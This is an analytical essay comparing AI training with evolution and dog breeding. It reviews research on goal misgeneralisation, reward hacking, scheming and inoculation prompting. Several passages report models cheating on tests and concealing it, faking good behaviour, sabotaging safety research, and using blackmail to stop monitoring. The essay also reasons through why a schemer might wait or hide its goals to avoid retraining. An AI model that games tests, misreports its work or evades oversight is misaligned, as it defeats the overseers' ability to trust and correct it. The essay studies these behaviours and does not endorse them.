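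If this is right, human desires are closer to what selection favoured than they are in the usual account. Selection favoured people who wanted sex, felt jealous and looked after their children, and people still do all three. Contraception also wasn't the first thing to separate sex from surviving children. Parents in some foraging societies have long limited their families by infanticide or neglect, so people were already weighing children against other things. The comparison may even be reassuring, because an engineer who trains a network to recognise pictures keeps the same criterion throughout, so the network should learn what the engineer wants more reliably than humans learned to want any one thing.

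This objection overstates both the continuity and the reassurance. A mother who resorts to infanticide has already gone through a dangerous pregnancy that used a great deal of energy, so contraception changes her situation far more than the objection allows. What training favours can also change while the criterion stays the same. In a Go program that learns by playing against itself, a tactic that beats the weak early versions stops winning once later versions learn to defend against it. One could reply that the program was always learning to win, but the moths were likewise always under selection to reproduce. The more important difference is that the Go program receives the result of each game, while no moth ever finds out its fitness.

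Another reply is that people have indeed kept their old desires but now act on them in new ways. Some drives, like the one behind blinking, leave almost no choice of behaviour, but curiosity, fear of death and concern for others leave the means almost entirely open. No earlier society could have attempted to eradicate smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. Humans did this with old drives and new knowledge, though an observer might have thought they had acquired a drive to eradicate diseases. An AI system could likewise keep exactly the goals it had in training and start to behave very differently once it knew more or had more power.

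Defenders of the objection answer that our ancestors would have understood the campaign against smallpox at once and probably approved of it, just as we can still understand what Homer's characters want. They argue that if an AI system extended its goals to new situations as naturally as people extended their hatred of disease, its designers should be pleased.

Unchanged goals are reassuring only if they were good for people in the first place. People have liked beef for a very long time, and the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in the seventeenth century after people had hunted it and taken over its habitat. The hunters and farmers did not need any new desire to do this.

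The objection does improve the wording of the weak conclusion, which becomes that selection can favour a desire because of its effects without producing a desire for those effects. The objection also weakens the claim that evolution pursued one exact goal and failed, a claim that makes the human case look more ominous than it is. It does much less to answer the worry that a system will pursue an old goal by new and dangerous means.

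### Genomes and networks

Natural selection changes genes, while training changes the network itself. The human genome has about three billion base pairs and, at two bits each, could fit in about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so genes can't specify them one by one. Genes determine the brain's layout, how it learns and what it finds rewarding, and experience shapes the rest. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight in a network according to the network's own errors.

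A developer in evolution's position could choose a network's layout and learning rules, but would then have to let it learn from whatever it encountered. If the result was bad, the developer could try slightly different settings on a new network but could never adjust the old one. Nobody trains AI systems this way. Evolution's indirect method failed to produce one particular abstract desire, but that is poor evidence that a much more direct method will fail too.

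Learning within a lifetime is a closer match to training than evolution is, and it supplies billions of cases instead of one. The results are also less alarming, because adults tend to value things similar to what they found rewarding earlier. A woman who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them, and more power would probably not change that.

Even so, as Turner argued, most people don't want reward above everything else, so the weak conclusion still holds under the new comparison. The good results are also partly due to the reward system children are born with, which responds to company, affection and other people's distress. Developers have to design their own rewards and can't simply copy the human system, because nobody fully understands it.

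Evolution also appears in arguments about how suddenly AI systems might improve. Soares uses the phrase "sharp left turn" for a point at which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new situations but its good behaviour does not. Humans seem to offer a precedent, since they went from stone tools to spacecraft while their genes changed very little. Pope (2023) rejects this precedent in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the population's genes remains. Humans found a way to pass their learning on, so knowledge could build up much faster than genes changed. AI training has no similar obstacle whose removal would cause a leap, because it doesn't regularly discard what a network has learned.

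Culture existed before humans, however. Young songbirds learn their songs from adults, and some chimpanzees learn from others how to crack nuts with stones. The ability to pass on learning therefore can't be the whole reason humans alone developed advanced technology. Even a full explanation of the human leap would not rule out an AI leap with a different cause.

In his 2025 review of the dispute, Steven Byrnes gives a central place to what he calls autonomous learning. Humans worked out science and technology without a teacher who already had the answers. A system that could do this would keep acquiring abilities that its developers had neither trained nor tested. It would then be more like early humans than like a chatbot whose weights no longer change.

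The difference between genomes and networks is the best reason to give the human case little weight as evidence about which goals training produces. It is a weaker answer to the concern that a system's abilities will outgrow the situations in which it learned its goals, because that could happen with any training method.

### Breeding

Developers choose what a system reads in training and which of its actions to reward. In this respect, training is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection. Breeders wanted dogs that could live with people, chose parents with that aim, and largely succeeded. Most breeds seldom attack people unprompted, and people bred many of the exceptions for aggression. Dogs don't pursue fitness either, but that doesn't matter to a breeder who wanted a gentle dog.

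The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this comparison in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He thought that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite plausibly have those traits across the whole present range of human ability. If the friendliest and most intelligent of them kept managing the breeding carefully, he thought, the traits might break down only at abilities far beyond ours.

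In some ways developers have better tools than breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once. Developers can also avoid some faults in the human reward system, which can make bullying and cheating feel good.

But a breeder can only select for traits he can observe. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Developers who reward a chatbot when users approve of it have the same problem. If a distressed user likes hearing that his delusions are true, training can reinforce the chatbot for agreeing with him.

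Suppose a dog became much more intelligent than any person but kept the desires that breeding had given it. It loves being stroked, fed and played with. It might take wonderful care of us, or it might build better owners, who never go out to work and never tire of throwing a ball, and then have no use for humans. Breeders could not have selected against the second kind of dog, because dogs of ordinary intelligence can't build owners, so the two kinds behave alike.

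Breeders who raised the dogs' intelligence slowly could check them at each stage and correct any faults they found. This is an advantage over natural selection, and it is the main reason breeding makes the strong conclusion less likely. The checks stop working if the dogs learn to hide what they would do, or gain powers that the breeders can't safely test. The dog example also supports the weak conclusion, since breeding for behaviour that pleases owners need not produce a desire for the owners' good.

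### When the system knows the objective

Selection could not favour a desire for descendants in animals that had no concept of descendants. A language model doesn't have this limitation. It has been trained on textbooks on evolution and can define inclusive fitness better than most people can. Its training data also includes a great deal about honesty, kindness and what people want from an assistant. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written a long description of the character and values it wants them to have, partly to teach them these concepts.

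Understanding a value is different from holding it, and a model that understands kindness can also write convincing dialogue for a murderer. But training can attach a system's behaviour to a concept only if the system has the concept, and our ancestors had no concept of fitness. One of the clearest explanations of why humans don't want fitness therefore doesn't apply to language models. They could at least learn to pursue the intended goal, which counts against the claim that training will usually produce the wrong one.

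But models have also read about rewards, tests and the people who grade them. Suppose a developer trains a system on 100 programming problems and uses an automatic check to decide the reward. The check is accurate on 97 problems, but on the other three it accepts only wrong answers. A system that always tries to solve the problem earns 97% of the possible reward. A system that tries to pass the check, and can tell when the check is faulty, earns all of it. Training will tend to favour the second system. If the check were accurate on all 100 problems, both systems would earn the same, so the rewards would not favour either.

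A system could also earn full reward without caring about reward, by solving most problems honestly and learning a few habits that happen to exploit the three faults in the reward. So a perfect score would not show that a system sought reward. But the example does show that such faults can favour reward-seeking once a system can represent the reward and predict the faults.

Turner is right that selection for reward need not produce a desire for reward, but evolution offers less reassurance than he takes from it. Our ancestors couldn't want fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model can already think about reward. So we can't learn from the human case how often a system that is able to want its training objective will come to want it.

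### How difficult is the problem?

The philosopher William MacAskill, responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, accepts evolution as a way to give a beginner the gist of how training works and to illustrate that a system may not do in new situations what its training rewarded. But he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment will be. He argues that developers are trying to make systems that pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar situations, whereas evolution had no such aim for fitness. Developers can also observe a system in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave, shape it in finer detail than selection could, and partly examine how it works inside. They can train it away from a general desire to copy itself or gain power, whereas evolution strongly favoured such desires.

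Defenders of the book reply that MacAskill gives the analogy a bigger role than the book does. On their reading, evolution is one of several examples showing that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The claim that alignment is extremely hard needs the further premises that developers will miss some of the complications and be unable to fix some of those they notice, and that others will appear only after a system has reflected on its goals for a long time or has built further systems. The book allows that the danger would be of a different kind if every complication appeared early and was easy to fix.

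This argument is better than the analogy alone, but it mostly shifts the disagreement with MacAskill to whether developers can find and fix the complications. His points about testing systems and looking inside them bear directly on that question. The answer depends on present and future methods, and human evolution provides little evidence about it.

One case settles little about how often processes like training produce a system with the wrong goal. Let *f* be the fraction that do, and suppose we start by treating every value of *f* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Our best estimate is then 1/2. After we learn that one such process, human evolution, produced the wrong goal, the probability density for *f* becomes 2*f* and the best estimate rises to 2/3. But the central 95% of the probability still runs from about 0.16 to 0.99, so failures could be fairly rare or almost universal. Even this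 calculation treats evolution as a fair sample of processes like training, which the differences between genomes and networks give us reason to doubt.

### Competition and "selfish" AI

Natural selection might also apply literally to AI systems. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems can meet the three conditions for selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. They vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy the designs that do well.

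Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI systems with few scruples. A company might instruct its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival instructs its own agent only not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options and will sometimes make more money. Other companies then copy the rival, even if none of them wanted the industry to go this way.

He supports the general point with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

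change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The first term measures how strongly having more of the trait is associated with leaving more copies. In the second term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. Nothing in the equation refers to genes.

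Suppose that half of 100 AI agents are willing to break the law (*z* = 1) and half are not (*z* = 0). Companies make an average of 1.5 copies of each unscrupulous agent and one copy of each law-abiding one. The first term of the Price equation is 0.125/1.25, or 0.10, so the unscrupulous share rises from 50% to 60%. If developers also find a fifth of the unscrupulous copies before release and retrain them to obey the law, the second term is −0.15/1.25, or −0.12, and the share falls to 48% instead. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't predict from them alone whether the trait will become more or less common.

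It is also unclear what a "selfish" AI would be. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, and says that it "does not refer to conscious selfish intent". He often counts an AI's behaviour as selfish when it takes over a task and leaves somebody without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts it as selfish when an AI helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well, because this reduces human control.

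Selfishness in this sense is not a motive, and it need not even be a function. If companies copy a system because it does a clerk's work cheaply, then doing that work is its function. The clerk's unemployment is a side effect, as the sound of the heart is a side effect of pumping blood. If a system instead spread because customers found it hard to remove, then being hard to remove would be its function, but this would not show that the system wanted to stay.

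Hendrycks's wording sometimes goes further, as when he predicts that AIs "willing to be deceptive, power-seeking, and immoral" will spread faster. Willingness sounds like a motive, and selection for deceptive behaviour doesn't establish one. He can reply that his argument doesn't need a motive, because people could gradually lose control to systems that had no wish to take it. This is a good reply, and it means that his argument is separate from the dispute about what training makes a system want. Even if some developers gave their systems exactly the goals they intended, less scrupulous systems could still displace them.

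Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals because nobody is choosing which ones breed. Dogs also meet all three conditions, but people choose which dogs breed and have often chosen meek and obedient ones. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people found them charming and bred from the dogs that had them. Saying that the spaniel's genes "manipulate" breeders through those ears adds nothing to this explanation.

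Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. They argue that AI systems were domesticated in this sense at the time of writing, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because an army could select AI systems for being lethal, just as some people have bred vicious dogs.

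Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. They concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that its designers understand it less well. But breeders also worked for centuries without understanding heredity, and though they had accidents, including poisonous potatoes, they didn't produce plants or animals that sought to dominate.

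The airline example is encouraging only where customers dislike the dangerous product. Passengers don't want to crash, but a company may be content with an agent that quietly breaks the law for it, since other people suffer the harm. Human control over which systems get copied doesn't answer Hendrycks's argument if the people in control choose the unscrupulous ones, but it does mean that his prediction depends on what buyers want, what they can detect and what the law punishes.

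Boudry and Friederich are more exact about motives than Hendrycks. They would call an AI system selfish if it understood its own situation and had its continued existence as one of its unconditional goals, and so desired it intrinsically, whatever its designers wanted. They consider the objection that such a system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that a system must already be selfish to do this, so the objection doesn't explain how the selfishness arises.

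Boudry and Friederich's reply works against a purely Darwinian account, but a system could have other reasons to hide its goals. Suppose a system wants only to keep a garden tidy and expects its developers to retrain it if they find out. It then has a reason to conceal this goal and avoid being replaced, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Boudry and Friederich deliberately set aside this kind of instrumental self-preservation because it doesn't depend on natural selection.

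They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power. Over many generations, selection would favour systems that kept themselves running and resisted anyone who tried to switch them off. Selection would not have to give them a desire to survive, since a system that only wanted more computing power might spread just as well. However, no ancestral animal understood fitness, while these systems could already understand what survival and copying are, so selection could favour a desire for survival or copying itself.

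## What trained AI systems turn out to pursue

Researchers can rerun AI training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with human evolution. They can then put the trained system in new situations and see what it does. These experiments give more direct evidence about AI systems than any comparison with humans, but the results can be hard to interpret because systems with different goals can behave alike.

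### Three motives that look alike

Suppose training produces a coding assistant whose programs almost always pass their tests. It may want to write programs that work. It may want a high score, and write working programs because they score well. Or it may want something its developers would object to, and score well so that they release it unchanged. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a system a schemer if it fakes good behaviour in training to get power later.

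All three assistants earn the same score, so training on these problems can't favour one over another. Developers can tell them apart only in situations where the assistants would act differently.

| Situation | Wants working programs | Wants a high score | Wants power later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are wrong | Writes a correct program, which fails | Writes an incorrect program, which passes | Does whatever it thinks the developers want to see |
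| Bad behaviour will openly earn reward | Carries on as usual | Behaves badly | May hold back and wait |
| It seems possible to escape oversight | Ignores the chance | Ignores it, unless it leads to a higher score | Takes it, if it believes the chance is real |

Carlsmith credits Holden Karnofsky with the idea of openly rewarding bad behaviour. This works on a system that wants a high score, because the developers know what it wants and can offer it. They don't know what a schemer wants, and even if they guess correctly, the schemer may do better by waiting. If it sees a 5% chance of eventually getting something it values 100 times as much as the developers' offer, waiting is worth five times as much to it as accepting.

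A system may also have none of these motives. It may have many habits that training rewarded, with nothing inside it that represents working programs, scores or power.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early experiment used a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. They tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The network still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

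Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their trained network got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The difference is too large to be chance, but the trained network was also better at surviving, which would have brought it a few more coins by accident. In one level, the network jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

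When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the network go for coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one in training.

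This remedy doesn't always work so easily. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner during training. The network kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably marked where the cheese was.

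They also built a maze in which the network needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the network still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The researchers compare such results with human evolution.

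The CoinRun network probably did not want to reach the end of the level. It had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times, though it would have stopped there if it had been pursuing what the critic valued. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to keep moving right, so no single goal explains both.

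Langosco and colleagues avoid the problem by speaking of a "behavioural objective", the reward that a system appears to be maximising. This describes the system as if it had a goal, just as a biologist might describe an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. That is enough to establish the weak conclusion for a trained network, because the network did not pursue the coin even though the reward was exact and the network performed well. But the network had seen only one kind of game and had no concept of a reward, so we can infer little from the experiment about what a language model would do.

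### Cheating with and without permission

Language models that write programs often learn to cheat. Their training usually rewards a program for passing automatic tests, and a program can sometimes pass them without solving the problem, for example by storing the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a study of reward hacking in coding environments from the company's real training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) says that models that learned to cheat on the tests also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. They faked good behaviour, sabotaged AI safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. This spread from one narrow fault to many others is called emergent misalignment. The Anthropic researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which meant adding a sentence or two to the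 training instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still cheated, but the wider misconduct mostly didn't appear.

Jose and Stastny built a small version of the experiment. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The instructions included hints about how to cheat. In some training runs, they also told the model in the instructions that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this setting. For comparison, they trained other models on a version in which cheating was impossible.

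The researchers then looked for misconduct in other situations. An automated auditor put each model through 101 scenarios, and another model rated the tested model's behaviour on eight scales, such as deceiving users or cooperating with harmful requests. Two more scores came from separate scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague to gain a larger role. Each model's overall score was the average of all ten, and a higher score meant worse behaviour.

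| How the model was trained | Did it learn to cheat? | Misconduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 in different runs |
| Instructions that permit cheating | Yes | Very similar to models that never cheated |
| Ordinary instructions, after reading documents that approve of cheating | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs |

In the first two rows, training rewarded the same behaviour by the same standard, and only the instructions differed. The models then behaved differently in other situations. Natural selection has no equivalent of these instructions, because nobody could tell an ancestral forager how to interpret the behaviour that was about to spread.

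### Does permission change the motive?

Motives may explain the difference. A model that cheats against its instructions may come to see itself as an assistant that breaks rules to get what it wants, which affects everything else it does, whereas a model that cheats with permission is only being obedient. Parents make a similar distinction between a child who lies to them and one who bluffs at cards.

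A simpler explanation works even where nothing resembles a motive. Under the cleaning robot's learning rule, a reward changes the weight less if the rewarded action was already likely. The reward that raised the weight by 0.35 when the robot had a 30% chance of binning the can would raise it by only 0.05 if an instruction had already brought that chance to 90%. Permission to cheat makes cheating more likely from the start, so training changes less, and the changes it does make may apply only when the permission is present.

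Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models directly on examples of bad behaviour, without using rewards. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the visible test by cheating. Models trained with an instruction to write such programs later cheated less under ordinary instructions than models trained without it. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. The more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it tended to protect against learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, the model hadn't learned to follow instructions, and choosing a prompt this way failed.

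One of their experiments has no moral content. A model learned to rate restaurant reviews from examples in which every review that mentioned the ambience was favourable and every other review was not. It then made mistakes on reviews where the pattern was reversed. Instructing it during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience prevented most of these mistakes. Because inoculation works even here, where guilt is not a plausible explanation, its success with cheating doesn't show that the model had a different motive.

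The protection also depends on the instructions a model receives later. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on programs with hidden security flaws while instructing them to be malicious. The models behaved well under ordinary instructions. But telling them they were evil brought out the misconduct fairly easily, and even an instruction that only mentioned writing insecure code brought out some of it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the general worry that common remedies may hide such behaviour until something in the context triggers it.

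These experiments show that the same rewarded behaviour can have different internal causes, because the models behave differently after training. It is less clear whether to call those causes motives. A model that has learned "cheat when told to" differs from one that has learned "cheat", but it may not want anything different.

### What a model professes

The most surprising result, in the third row of the table, comes from Jose and Stastny. They tested whether a model could learn the permissive view of cheating before it was trained on the faulty programming problems, without any special instructions during that training. They first trained the model on about 56,000 generated documents, such as imaginary news articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults in their tests. They then trained it on the programming problems.

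The documents seemed to work. The model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debate, and applied it to related questions. It also rated its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse elsewhere than models trained without the documents. All four runs with documents scored higher for misbehaviour than the five without. Only one of the 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine gives so large a difference, hence the reported *p*-value of 0.008.

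Some of the misconduct appeared before the reward training. The documents alone made the model more likely to interfere with the monitoring system, perhaps because it associated having a favourable view of cheating with being bad. The difference between the groups remained when the monitoring scenario was excluded (*p* = 0.016).

Jose and Stastny think the model had learned from its original training text that cheating goes with other kinds of wrongdoing, and that the documents were too few to undo this. To test the idea, they wrote roughly 19,000 new documents linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, an association the model did not already have. A model that was trained on these documents and then learned to cheat gave many more answers that appealed to consequences, although neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. So documents could add an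 association more easily than they could remove one. But the study used one model and one set of problems, and companies can train on far more text.

The model's stated opinion was a bad guide to its motives. Anyone who had interviewed it before the reward training would have expected it to cheat without wider effects. People misjudge their own motives too, as Hagen's jealous husbands may have done, but others can at least check what people say against a long record of their behaviour.

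It is also unclear how often training that rewards cheating leads to wider misconduct. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic study in 2026 with open models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises their result as consistent cheating but misalignment that varied between models and runs. Average misconduct was highest when an instruction asked the model to hack, the opposite of what inoculation should produce, but the researchers agree that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much from this. The summarising paper adds, as its title indicates, another case of cheating without serious misconduct.

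### Right answers reached in the wrong way

Rewarding cheating can have bad effects. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that such effects can occur even when cheating is never rewarded.

Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several visible tests, one of which was wrong. The instructions encouraged it to pass the tests by any means, and it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers discarded every answer in which it cheated, checking many by hand, and kept 146 honest ones. They then trained the model on these answers, but replaced the instructions with neutral ones. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than it had before training. When they kept the original instructions during training, it cheated less.

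The cause seems to be the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one, it considered adding a special case to satisfy an incorrect test, then decided to write the correct program first. Training on such passages taught the model to think about passing tests even when nobody had mentioned it, and this led it to cheat more often on new problems.

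The researchers did the reverse of inoculation by removing the instructions that asked for bad behaviour, and the model learned some of that behaviour even from good examples.

The same 146 answers also increased cheating in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. For those two models, the honest endings apparently mattered more than the suspicious reasoning. But in every model, training with the neutral instructions led to more cheating than training with the original ones.

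Turner, who supervised the work, thinks the result supports his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A reader of the study objected that it tests a narrower claim. The model was trained to reproduce text that included the written reasoning, so it is not very surprising that it did. Turner's claim also concerns computations inside the network that nobody can read. Training on the answers alone would help separate the two claims, and Azarbal agreed this would be valuable.

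Even if only the narrower claim holds, the result shows that training differs from natural selection, which can't favour one motive over another unless they lead to different behaviour. When a model is trained on reasoning it has written out, training can reinforce that reasoning along with the answer, even if the reasoning made no difference to the answer. Developers can therefore influence more than a breeder can, but they can also accidentally reinforce bad reasons while rewarding only good behaviour.

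### When training might favour reward-seeking

Cheating on tests doesn't show that a model wants reward. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, asks when training would produce a model that does. *Physics of RL* divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. Let *z* be the probability that it reasons about reward, *x* its average reward when it does, and *y* its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected reward is then

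*zx* + (1 − *z*)*y*

Training can raise this by improving either skill or by changing how often the model reasons about reward. The post treats all three quantities as S-shaped functions of underlying numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest version, with one kind of task and equal learning speeds, training pushes on these numbers with the following strengths:

- reasoning about reward more often: *z*(1 − *z*)(*x* − *y*)
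- doing better when reasoning about reward: *zx*(1 − *x*)
- doing better without it: (1 − *z*)*y*(1 − *y*)

Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts and earns 0.6 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. The push towards reasoning about reward is only about 0.002, because the model so rarely does it, while the push to improve the ordinary skill is about 0.24. The ordinary skill soon catches up, and reasoning about reward then has no advantage.

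Now suppose the model trains on 1,000 kinds of task. Skill at one kind may not help with another, so the push on each ordinary skill remains 0.24. But a model that learns to work out what the grader rewards can use that skill on every task. If it transfers fully, the pushes toward it from all the tasks add up to about 2, and reasoning about reward can take over before the ordinary skills catch up.

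The post's main prediction is therefore that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the more kinds of task are needed to produce reward-seeking, and in the simulations this relationship is close to a straight line on log-log axes. The prediction holds only if reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the other skills do.

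In this model, if a kind of reasoning never occurs (*z* is zero), there is no push towards it, however many different tasks there are. Our ancestors never reasoned about fitness, so there was no push towards such reasoning in them either.

The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two types and assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is also thinking about reward. Readers pointed out that it ignores any disadvantage of the extra reasoning, and that many useful abilities unrelated to reward, such as arithmetic, also transfer widely.

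The model compares reward-seeking with narrow skills, but a general tendency to work out what the user wants would also transfer between tasks, so variety alone would favour both over narrow skills. Faulty checks, like the three in a hundred considered earlier, would favour reward-seeking over the intended goal. A developer who varied the tasks and also repaired the checks might get a general motive that is also the intended one.

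The post also uses "reward-seeking" more broadly than usual, to cover both models that want reward for its own sake and schemers that want it as a means to something else. Even if its prediction is correct, we wouldn't know which of these to expect. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* adds that the result can depend on which strategies a model happens to try first, because the model uses a strategy more after it succeeds early. In that case, two developers could use the same rewards and produce models with different motives.

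No experiment has yet confirmed these predictions. *Physics of RL* proposes training small numbers of models on tasks where reasoning about reward is useful, increasing the variety of tasks, and measuring whether such reasoning spreads as predicted.

### Signs of attention to scoring

Some models do reason about how people will judge them. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and they broke fewer rules when they thought they were. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they thought they were being tested. *Physics of RL*, whose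 author worked on the study, cites examples from it of models reasoning about reward without anyone trying to make them do so.

A model can recognise a test without wanting to pass it. A driver who slows down on seeing a police car may only want to avoid a fine, and not care what the police think. A model may behave better in a test because it wants a good score, because it wants developers to release it, or because its training text associates tests with careful behaviour.

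In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test environment, obtained hidden solutions and then tried to conceal this. The estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the attempts to cheat, and METR considered none of these figures reliable. R&D World quotes OpenAI's own description of the model, in which the company also acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results.

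METR's finding comes from outside OpenAI, though OpenAI reviewed and approved the report before publication. It is good evidence that a very capable model often does what scores well instead of what the task requires. The concealment is more suggestive than the cheating, because a program that merely repeats a rewarded trick has no obvious reason to hide it. But if earlier training penalised cheating only when graders noticed it, concealment could also be a rewarded habit.

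A model's stated intentions sometimes suggest a more innocent motive than seeking reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that were supposed to fix software bugs by working from a description of each bug. In one case the agent wrote that it would check whether a more recent fix existed, then installed a later version of the software and read the solution there. This would have earned a reward under the tests, and the developers counted it as reward hacking. But a human programmer who wanted the software to work might well do the same, and the agent mentioned neither tests nor a score when it gave its reason.

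Xiaomi's developers responded by building another agent that searched the training environments for ways to cheat. They closed the gaps it found and repeated the search until the agent could find no more. This resembles moving the coin in CoinRun, because it removes situations in which cheating earns more reward than the intended work. It leaves in place any that the agent misses, and a later model may be better at finding them.

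### Score or habit?

There are two main ways to read this evidence. Models that cheat may want a high score and use their general intelligence to get it. Or they may be acting on a collection of habits that raised scores in training, much as people act on adaptations that raised their ancestors' fitness.

A desire for a score would explain why models find new ways to cheat when developers block the old ones, and also how they reason about graders. But a model could also find new ways to cheat because it has acquired a general habit of looking for shortcuts, without representing reward at all. Finding new shortcuts is therefore weaker evidence for a desire for reward than it first appears.

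Habits explain more easily than a desire for reward why the effects of cheating depend on the instructions given during training, and why reasoning about tests can spread when only honest answers are left in the training data. Habits also fit the behavior of the CoinRun network, which kept moving to the right after it had passed the wall. This doesn't rule out a desire for reward in larger models, and one model may well have both.

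A better test would change only what earns reward. Suppose a model has learned to pass faulty tests by cheating, then reads a file during its work that contains convincing evidence that graders now reward only honest reports of failure. A model that wants a high score should start reporting failures at once, while one that cheats out of habit should continue until further training changes it. The evidence must not be an instruction, because an obedient model would follow it whatever it thought about reward.

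The change also has to separate reward from the intended task. If graders now reward honesty, a model that wants a high score and a model that wants to do good work will both be honest. Researchers would therefore need another case where the evidence indicates that graders reward something useless, such as a program that prints the same word a thousand times. The model that wants a high score will write that program, while the one that wants to do good work will write a useful program and lose the reward. The model with the old habit will keep trying to pass the tests, like the chess program that protects its pieces in a game won by losing them.
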